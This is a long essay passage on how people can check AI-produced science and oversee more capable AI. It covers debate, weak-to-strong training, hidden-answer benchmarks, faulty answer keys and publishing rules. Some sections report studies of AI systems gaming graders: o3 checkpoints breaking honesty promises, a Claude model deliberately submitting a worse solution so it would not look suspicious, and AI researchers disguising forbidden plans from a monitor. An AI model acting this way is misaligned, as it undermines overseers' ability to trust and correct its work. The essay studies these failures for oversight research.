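When people want to understand a result in order to find errors, other ways of finding errors can partly replace that understanding. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) argues that answers are fragile if they come without steps people can follow, so somebody very skilled has to check them. This is a good reason to doubt an AI's unsupported answer to a research question, but a much weaker reason to doubt the Riemann proof, which several proof checkers have accepted. Koskinen's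 argument also depends largely on the need to control errors, but a lower error rate wouldn't fully answer it, because Koskinen also wants somebody to take responsibility for value judgements, such as whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

Understanding why a result holds can show where it stops applying, which a record of success can't do. Penicillin kills bacteria by interfering with the construction of their cell walls. A doctor who knows this can predict that it won't work on viruses, which have no cell walls, without testing it on each one. A doctor who knew only that penicillin had cured 300 infections couldn't tell which new infections were similar enough for that record to apply. Anyone who relies on an AI system's record also has to ask whether its next result is similar enough to the earlier ones.

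Even a long record of success won't satisfy someone who values understanding for its own sake. Hullman quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who judged mathematical work by whether it helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". A million correct theorems that nobody understood would fail this standard. Tao refuses to call a proof complete until a person can explain it. His position depends partly on the same value, though he also argues that understanding mathematics helps people apply it well in the real world. Friedman's objection to proof certificates also depends on what people gain from working through a proof.

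The cancer patient example is a good answer to people who would withhold an effective treatment that nobody understands because they value understanding for its own sake. Few people would put a stranger's curiosity above the patient's life. The example is a much weaker answer to people who worry about errors, since it shows only that a desperate patient should accept a large risk of error.

People who value understanding for its own sake can still rely on a result before anyone understands it. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists could use the result while others tried to work out why the proof succeeds. The danger is that young mathematicians will have less reason to enter the field once the answer is known, as happened with finite simple groups.

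## What can science teach about overseeing AI more capable than people?

A scientist who can't check an AI system's result can often set it aside until someone finds a way to test it. The people who train AI systems have less freedom to wait. In much of training, a person or a program, which researchers call a grader, scores the system's outputs, and developers adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If a convincing mistake gets a high score, the system becomes more likely to make that kind of mistake again.

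Overseeing AI gets harder as systems improve, because judges have to score work they couldn't have produced and may be unable to assess. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI. Science is a good place to test these methods, because researchers can sometimes hide a known answer from both the judge and the AI and reveal it afterwards.

### How can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

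Suppose an AI system reports that a new drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, and the judge isn't a statistician. One approach is to break the question into parts that the judge can handle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. Applied to the drug, it would go through repeated cycles:

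1. AI assistants answer smaller questions, such as whether the script counts any patients twice and whether the two groups were alike at the start.
2. The judge combines their answers into a verdict on the whole report.
3. Developers train the AI to reach such verdicts directly.
4. The improved AI helps with harder questions in the next cycle.

This works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts will still disagree about some of the parts. For example, somebody has to decide how much it matters that nurses used a different cuff on each group.

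A judge can also ask an AI for critiques, since it is much easier to confirm that lines 40 to 52 of a script count 31 patients twice than to search the whole script for mistakes. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Critics may therefore improve only as fast as the work gets harder to criticise.

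In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks a winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may need to examine only the point on which they disagree. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Debate can fail if a wrong argument is so long and complicated that the honest system can't find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on when debate remains reliable despite such arguments.

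In weak-to-strong training, developers expect the judge to make mistakes. They train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope that the strong model learns the task without the errors. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% with the teacher's answers, it has gained 15 of the possible 20 percentage points, or 75% of the gap in performance.

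To test any of these methods, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They can ask non-experts to answer hard questions with an AI's help, then check the responses against answers experts have provided. If the non-experts get close to the experts' accuracy, the method has made up for some of their missing knowledge.

### How well have the methods worked?

Early results on debate were encouraging. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, after AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without help, and AI judges 76%, up from 48%. But these judges lacked only the text of a story, which a debater can quote, and it is harder to help a judge who lacks years of training in statistics.

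Consultancy did worse than debate in several experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A referee who questions one chatbot about a paper is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

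*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. In five experiments with 507 people, debate helped participants correct their judgements. People who began with less confidence benefited more, and judgements held with high confidence after a debate were more reliable. In more than 40 experiments with weaker AI models as judges, debate's effect on accuracy ranged from significant improvement to decline.

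Researchers often use a weak AI model in place of a person supervising a stronger system, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. These results suggest that weak models are a poor substitute, and that debate may help people more than experiments with AI judges indicate. Ten discoveries are too few to show which kinds of scientific questions debate suits.

The best method may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI systems work through their disagreement together. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better with cooperation than with debate, but two stronger ones did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of AI systems. Cooperation also lacks one of debate's main protections, because two systems that share a mistake have no reason to look for it.

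Oversight becomes harder as the difference in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in skill, but the rates for all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Ten problems with hidden answers

The First Proof project tests AI on unpublished mathematics. For each batch, mathematicians contribute ten problems from their own research, along with proofs that have never appeared online. An AI system therefore can't look up the answers, but the organisers know that each problem has a fairly short solution.

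The organisers published the first batch of problems for a week in February 2026 and did not grade the attempts. Google DeepMind says its system, Aletheia, solved six of the ten problems. OpenAI also ran a model on all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited about 30 expert referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Four systems had up to 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names to hide which system wrote each one, and sent each solution to two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A gap counted as minor only if a referee was confident that a competent mathematician could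 fix it without anyone having to check the correction.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees, while no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem. Referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but covered the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A judge who sampled steps at random would therefore mostly see sound work.

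Even experts with time to read didn't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referees' reports into a test for AI proof checkers. It excluded one error-filled system and any solution on which the referees disagreed, leaving only 16 of the 39 solutions.

The third batch, in October 2026, discouraged systems from guessing. A wrong solution could lose points, while a blank or openly partial one scored zero for correctness. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one, answering would raise the expected score only if the system was more than 50% likely to be right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system Siege left some problems unanswered.

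First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra each solved two more problems than their counterparts in the previous batch, but the problems and the scoring had changed, so better AI may not account for all of the improvement.

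First Proof shows that experts can still judge AI mathematics at this level if somebody brings them together and limits the number of proofs. But the organisers accept only problems with human proofs of a few pages (at most 12 in the third batch), so the project can't test how well people would judge a proof that no mathematician could have found.

### What happens when the AI is more reliable than the answer key?

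Grading is much quicker when a problem has a single numerical answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many adapt a calculation from a recent paper, for example by changing the number of dimensions. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a program can grade them.

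GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with access to the web and ordinary software tools, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web it solved 46. Each system made only one full run, so a repeat could give slightly different scores. The one problem that Astra missed with web access, which no other system solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution relied on a loose reading of the question.

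Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first. When the researchers went back to the specialists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, all of these answers turned out to be right.

The stronger systems' real mistakes were also harder to notice. Two weaker systems used formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four, an error an expert would spot quickly. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper but used its starting conditions instead of the slightly different ones in the question.

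Errors in an answer key can lower the score of an AI that is more accurate than the key. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and the AI is wrong on 20. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about one question. The AI then disagrees with the key on 69 questions and scores 93.1%, although it is right on 98% of them. In 49 of the 69 disagreements, or 71%, the AI is right and the key is wrong.

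A perfect system would score only 95% on this test, while one that had learned to reproduce all 50 mistakes in the answer key would score 100%. Developers who used the key to train a system would therefore reward it for copying human errors.

Real tests have had worse answer keys and graders than this. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six widely used physics tests. On three that drew on public exercises, they examined 152 GPT-5.6-Sol answers that the tests had marked wrong. Only four were real mistakes. The rest came from wrong reference answers, badly posed questions, and grading programs that rejected correct answers. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and received no credit because the key had the same value written as √6P/18.

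After corrections, the model's score on the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The new score probably overstates the model's ability. The auditors checked only questions on which every attempt had failed and removed the flawed ones, leaving 116 of 202 questions. They had no comparable reason to look for questions on which the model's answer matched a faulty answer key.

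Re-examining disagreements is still a good remedy as long as an expert can recognise the right answer, as the physicists in both projects could. But the expert is then judging the AI's argument instead of reaching the answer independently. If the expert can't follow the argument, a disagreement shows only that the expert, the AI or both are wrong.

### Nature doesn't learn what the referee will miss

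Training an AI can produce errors that are adapted to the methods people use to check it, whereas contamination in a sample can mislead a biologist but hasn't adapted to the biologist's methods. Tao relates this to Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target) and argues that AI is unusually good at finding the difference between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

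Suppose a system makes 100 errors and its reviewers catch 80. Developers then train it on the reviewers' verdicts, which removes nine-tenths of the errors that reviewers can catch and none of the others. The system now makes 28 errors instead of 100, and the reviewers catch 8 of them. Their success rate has fallen from 80% to 29% even though they are no less skilled, so the earlier rate is no longer a reliable guide to how many errors they miss.

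A system may also learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. This is difficult to detect, because such a system behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

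| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A developer who saw only the late version that expected rewards for honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it was honest.

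These versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since the early version broke its promise less often after training on either set. But that effect can't explain why the two late copies behaved so differently, so the experiment is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader wants.

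Højmark and colleagues also cite an example from Anthropic's tests of a Claude Mythos model. The model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Scientists adapt to their referees too. Researchers who try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want are exploiting a weakness in the review process, and people who invent data exploit it more directly. Fraud is therefore a better model than honest error for this part of the oversight problem, and science has a worse record of catching fraud. Outsiders took more than 20 years to identify the suspected tampering in the data on deadlines and proofreading, and they needed the underlying files.

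### Mistakes that later work can't correct

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of how science recovers from poor judgement. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments counted against the aether, and physicists gave it up after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. The mistaken belief had done little harm in the meantime.

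Developers can't count on correcting a mistake later if it leads them to release a dangerous system. An AI that deletes a company's backups or helps somebody make a weapon may do irreparable damage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important safety judgements therefore have to be right the first time.

Medicine offers a partial answer. Doctors also can't undo a fatal side effect, so they test a new drug on a few people before giving it to thousands. Developers can likewise give an AI system limited powers and extend them slowly. But a drug doesn't become safer because it is in a trial, while the o3 experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on what appears to be graded. Good behaviour with limited powers is therefore weaker evidence of what the system would do with more.

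Some oversight questions also have no answer that can be checked later. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Doctors can later find out how accurately it predicted each patient's survival, but no experiment can settle whether the younger patient should have priority over the one who has waited longer. Debate might help a judge understand the arguments, but nobody can score the verdict as they would in a test on scientific discoveries.

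People can still check whether a system follows a rule they have agreed on, such as giving priority to whoever has waited longest. The disagreement then shifts to which rule to choose, where it belongs, but an AI that helps draft the rule can influence that choice too.

### Can AI systems do the research that keeps AI safe?

Research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, is a science that AI could speed up. If an AI system produces this research and people can't check it, they face the problems of superhuman science and AI oversight at the same time. A mistake in the research could also weaken the methods people later use to find mistakes.

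Anthropic tried this with weak-to-strong training. Its *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a small teacher model and a larger student. AI researchers based on Claude then worked for five more days (800 hours in total) and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. They also exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production.

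*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment on ten known faults, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and exploiting a flawed measure of success. A team of five AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault, proposing training methods, trying them on small models and building on each other's results. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five tests, so a single test without improvement reduced the score to zero.

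People had chosen the tests beforehand, and the AI researchers never saw the questions. For each fault, the method that scored best also reduced the fault on another test that the AI researchers didn't know about. This is the hidden-answer approach again, and it makes the improvements much more believable than scores on the original tests alone would.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The contest was uneven, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI researchers' winning method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its advantage must be luck.

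A monitoring system caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, it copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods was among the reported winners. But Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and much of the monitoring, so the monitor may have missed the same things as the researchers, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it caught.

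Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to the real problem, in which a weaker AI trains a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment work. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that kind of audit, which covered only the ten faults.

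In both projects, people judged the research mainly through scores, and their most important decision was what to measure. That approach is reasonable for faults that somebody has already described and can test for, but it helps little with finding faults nobody has thought of or judging whether a new system is safe overall.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about that overall judgement. They expect it to combine many studies that may share an assumption, and a second calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten studies all clear it. Each would always clear an honest system and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

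Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would let any system pass. A scheming system would then pass all ten about 10.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the chance that this one is scheming would be about 9%. Even if every study reported its result correctly, a reader who treated them as independent would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 90.

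Researchers can at least measure how well people find such problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in research papers while a second team, also using AI, tries to find them. Like the contributors to First Proof, the first team knows the answers, so it can count the errors the second team misses. If reviewers missed half the errors, their approval would be a poor reason to release a system whose safety research they had checked in the same way.

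## Which rules and institutions could preserve human checking?

Planting errors in a paper can show how much reviewers miss, but they may do badly simply because they had too little time or no access to the code. Rules and institutions could give reviewers more of both. Most proposals would give checkers more of one thing they need (time, competence, access or independence) but do little for the others. They also tend to depend on people who gain nothing by complying.

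### Limits on submissions

Many scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free server, before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

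The cap is meant to give moderators more time. Moderators decide whether a paper belongs on arXiv but don't judge whether its results are right, so the cap would help verification mainly by leaving readers fewer papers to sort through.

arXiv's author cap hasn't stopped submissions from growing so far. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged just under 3% a month. October's total might have been higher without the cap, so one month of data can't show that the cap had no effect.

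One likely reason is that the cap counts only the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit. Five people who write together can still post ten papers a month. Counting every author would close this loophole but would be worse, because the ATLAS experiment at CERN lists roughly 3,000 authors on a typical paper, and the whole collaboration would be limited to two papers a month.

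Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap mostly misses the people who cause the trouble. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council has attributed much of the strain to a fairly small share of authors, and a paper mill can rotate submitters as easily as an honest group can. But a student with three thesis chapters to post has to wait, and rejected papers also count towards the limit. Avasthi would rather have arXiv speed up papers that come with data, code and a record of what AI tools did, and examine the others more closely.

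That would improve access, and such records are hard to fake for a study that never took place. But an AI agent can also run a worthless analysis and document it perfectly, so records would help moderators reject invented studies more than pointless ones.

arXiv also has a rule aimed at authors who don't read what they submit. They risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. Such signs are cheap to confirm, and honest authors have little to fear. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts that staff can enforce the ban at this scale. Authors can also avoid it by running a reference checker, which removes the invented references but leaves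 any mistakes in the analysis.

Editors can temporarily stop taking papers. One social science preprint server paused new papers about AI for 90 days, except for those a journal had already accepted and empirical research on AI in society. A pause gives staff time to write a policy, but it turns away good work along with bad, and authors can submit elsewhere or wait until it ends.

### Rules for releasing AI-generated mathematics

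Mathematicians have focused on what should accompany a result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came out of a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Of its 23 recommendations, 11 are for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and nonprofit funders, and four for policymakers.

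Several rules would make a referee's work easier. Mathematicians should disclose the tools they used, give complete references, and supply formal proofs where feasible. Human authors remain solely responsible for correctness. When an AI system produces the central arguments, organisations could require a person to describe them, or require an outside review before submission. They should also insist on peer-reviewed publication and not accept a press release in its place.

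Authors would have to spend their own time on most of this. There is no evidence yet that the declaration has changed what they do, and nobody checks whether signatories comply. Rules that rely on honesty can fail badly, as ICML's ban on referees using language models did.

None of the 23 recommendations is addressed to AI companies. The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and asks those who collaborate with industry to meet at least the standards they expect of colleagues.

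A second group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, addressed the companies directly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that the model's progress had surprised the company's mathematicians (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up AGMAI as an independent, unpaid group instead. According to AGMAI, its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and it has no power over any company's decisions.

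AGMAI received over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the advice is for companies that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should post a preprint, send it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should release it with enough material for others to study it, and help pay for that work.

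This is more permissive than Tao's rule that authors shouldn't publish a result they can't explain. Outsiders can start checking sooner, but a company can also pass most of the work of understanding to people who never asked for it.

### Did AI companies follow the guidance?

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the group's recommendations, and it did follow some of them.

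| What AGMAI asked companies to do | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Said that it was important to continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the cost | Published 10 summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
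| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean code with fewer than half of the manuscripts and promised more |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it attempted |
| Fund work on human understanding, with independent nonprofits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The Association for Human Mathematics, which urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, says that the company ignored the central premise of AGMAI's advice (AHM 2026). OpenAI did reject AGMAI's first request, but it at least partly met several of the detailed recommendations, which AGMAI wrote for companies that would go on testing private models. The most serious shortfall for checkers is that OpenAI provided only 10 summaries, so readers of almost all of the 722 manuscripts have no account of how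 the model reached the result.

OpenAI changed its approach for three more results on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. This is closer to what AGMAI wanted, although OpenAI still chose whom to approach.

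Other companies have also complied selectively. The Riemann proof from Anthropic's Alpöge was fully formalised but came without a readable paper, although AGMAI had asked for both. Companies seem to find it easier to supply what a computer can produce and check than what takes mathematicians' time.

### Records, registries and access

Logs of an AI agent's work can reveal faults that are missing from the paper, but they can't reveal an earlier search that somebody ran in private. Registering a study before it starts is one remedy.

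Medicine has tried requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials, funded by one US institute, of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published later, when registration was required, two did. Other things changed over those years, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may explain only part of the fall. But it is hard to see how researchers could have kept switching to whichever outcome looked best once their original choice was public.

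Registering research done by AI would be harder, because an agent may change its plan hundreds of times a day. A laboratory could still register the question, the measure of success and the data it has set aside for the final test. AGMAI's request for a count of failed problems serves a similar purpose, because solving 10 of 12 problems is much stronger evidence of reliability than solving 10 of 4,000.

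Formal proofs suit a registry particularly well because software can recheck all of them, whereas no journal could ask its referees to reread everything they had approved. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection for the proof assistant Isabelle, has existed since 2004, and its maintainers keep old entries working as the software changes. A registry for AI-generated Lean proofs could store each theorem with the trusted statement that Lean's comparator tool needs. If somebody found a bug in Lean's kernel, the registry could run every stored proof through the repaired version.

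The registry could also record who has read each definition, to show where people still need to look. The entry for the 5,600 crucial lines behind Axiom's classification theorem might still be blank. Somebody would have to pay for the expensive computers that the largest proofs would need.

Checkers may also need access to the AI system that produced a result. In November, OpenAI offered 200,000 researchers free access to its frontier models. This helps those who couldn't afford them, but access to released models doesn't let anyone test an internal model that produced a result months earlier. It also makes checkers dependent on the company, and perhaps on a system that makes the same mistakes as the one they are checking. The Leiden working group therefore wants public computing facilities, and research laboratories that are financially independent of industry.

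Companies have begun to give some outsiders closer access for safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that cover on-site work, conflicts of interest and publication. Companies could make similar arrangements for science. Outsiders now have to take a company's word for how often its model fails, but a visiting mathematician could check by rerunning the model on a few dozen problems.

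### Who would pay for more tests?

Better records can't supply new data, but funders can pay for replications. An early grant to the Brazilian project implies a cost of roughly $3,000 per valid replication, so 1,000 would cost about $3 million. Many experiments cost far more, and money isn't the only obstacle. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50 from 23. None of the 193 was described fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking the original scientists. Paid replication therefore works much better if funders also require scientists to share complete methods and materials.

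Shared automated laboratories could reduce the cost of each test. The US National Science Foundation has a programme of up to $100 million for a network of programmable cloud laboratories, which scientists can use remotely. The network could help reduce the backlog of untested hypotheses, but it could also worsen the shortage of checking if scientists used all its time to produce new results.

Funders could prevent that by reserving some of the capacity for checks. A laboratory that ran 10,000 experiments a month and reserved 5% of them could repeat 400 experiments from sites with different robots or software and run 100 hidden calibration samples. No direct evidence yet shows that a network like this makes published results more reliable, so its funders should measure its effect from the start.

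### Keeping people able to check

Airlines have a similar problem with pilots who rarely fly by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions.

There is reasonable evidence that practice matters. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study compared existing groups and did not test extra practice, and it doesn't show whether the 2013 advice worked. Three years after that advice, the US transport department's inspector general found that the aviation agency was in a poor position to know how often pilots flew by hand.

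Automation harmed pilots' ability to diagnose failures more than their hand-flying, so institutions should choose carefully which scientific skills to protect. Looking for a hidden fault in a dataset without AI help would be more useful practice for a biologist than a routine task like calculating variances on paper. Doing this one afternoon a month would take less than 3% of a working year.

Students could reproduce published results as coursework, as many already do in political science and economics. An AI agent can now rerun a typical analysis for a few dollars, so the student's result is less useful than it used to be, but the practice is more valuable, provided the student does the work. A teacher could add two errors to the original code and grade the student on finding them. Chemistry students could interpret a set of diffraction patterns before they see the software's analysis. The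 evidence on AI and skill loss makes such exercises a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown how much unaided practice a scientist needs.

People also need a reason to use these skills. Universities reward new papers much more than refereeing or replication, and a hiring committee could change that with little effort by asking candidates for one good check alongside their best papers. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) tested more direct rewards in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, a trial with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Offering referees $100 for a report within four weeks made them faster, and telling them that the journal would publish their turnaround times had a smaller effect in the same direction. Neither had much effect on the quality of their reports or on how many agreed to review. To get more thorough checks, a journal would have to reward thoroughness,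 perhaps by paying extra for errors that the editor confirms.

### Competition, signatures and delay

All of these measures take time, so a laboratory that skips them can publish before a more careful competitor and may get the credit. Relying on each laboratory to check its results voluntarily is therefore a weak protection.

A rule that applies to everyone removes much of the disadvantage. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials in the main US registry rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000. The journals could enforce this because medical researchers needed to publish in them. An AI company can announce a proof on its own website, so it doesn't need journals, which is why AGMAI could only advise. Governments and large customers have more power over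 companies, but they have less reason to care about the proof of a theorem.

Even under a universal rule, authors may sign off on work without checking it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Whether or not it was accurate, an author who must approve 60 pages of AI-written analysis by Friday will be tempted to skim them. The Leiden rule makes that author responsible for errors, but doesn't show whether they looked for any.

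Editors can check whether authors understand their own papers by having a referee choose one step of the argument and asking an author to explain it on a short call. This would expose authors like those at ICLR who couldn't answer questions about their own papers. Half an hour per paper is too much for 40,000 papers but manageable for a few hundred.

The harm from delay is harder to dismiss. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year if it works, and a decisive check takes six months. If the treatment works, waiting for the check means 500 people die who could have lived. Suppose also that if the treatment is harmful and doctors don't wait, it kills 2,000 people before anyone notices. Waiting saves lives on average only if the chance of harm is above 20%, the point where expected deaths are the same either way (0.2 × 2,000 = 0.8 × 500). At a 5% chance of harm, waiting would prevent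 100 deaths on average but lead to 475.

So requiring every result to be checked before anyone uses it is asking too much. But the example depends on a treatment that saves many lives at once, and most papers don't report one. A six-month wait for a theorem about finite groups harms almost nobody. Scientists can also release a result while they check it, as long as they label it clearly and can withdraw it.

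### Checking a random sample in depth

Checks often become a formality because they are applied to everything. Suppose a journal has 1,000 papers, 200 of which contain a serious error, and 1,000 hours of expert time. With one hour per paper, the experts might find 5% of the errors, or 10. If they chose 50 papers at random and spent 20 hours on each, about 10 of those papers would contain an error, and the experts might find eight of those errors.

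The two methods find about the same number of errors, but they give the journal very different estimates of how many of its papers are seriously wrong. The estimate is 1% from the quick check and 16% from the thorough one (95% confidence interval about 7% to 29%). That interval is wide, but it includes the true figure of 20%, and an editor who saw it would know that the journal needed to make changes.

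Random checks can also discourage carelessness in the papers nobody examines. If a flawed paper has a 5% chance of being selected and the experts have an 80% chance of finding the error, it has a 4% chance of being caught. Many authors would take that risk once. But someone who submits 25 such papers has a 64% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.96²⁵), and the journal could then examine the other 24. Random checks therefore put the most pressure on careless authors who publish a great deal, whom arXiv's cap has trouble reaching.

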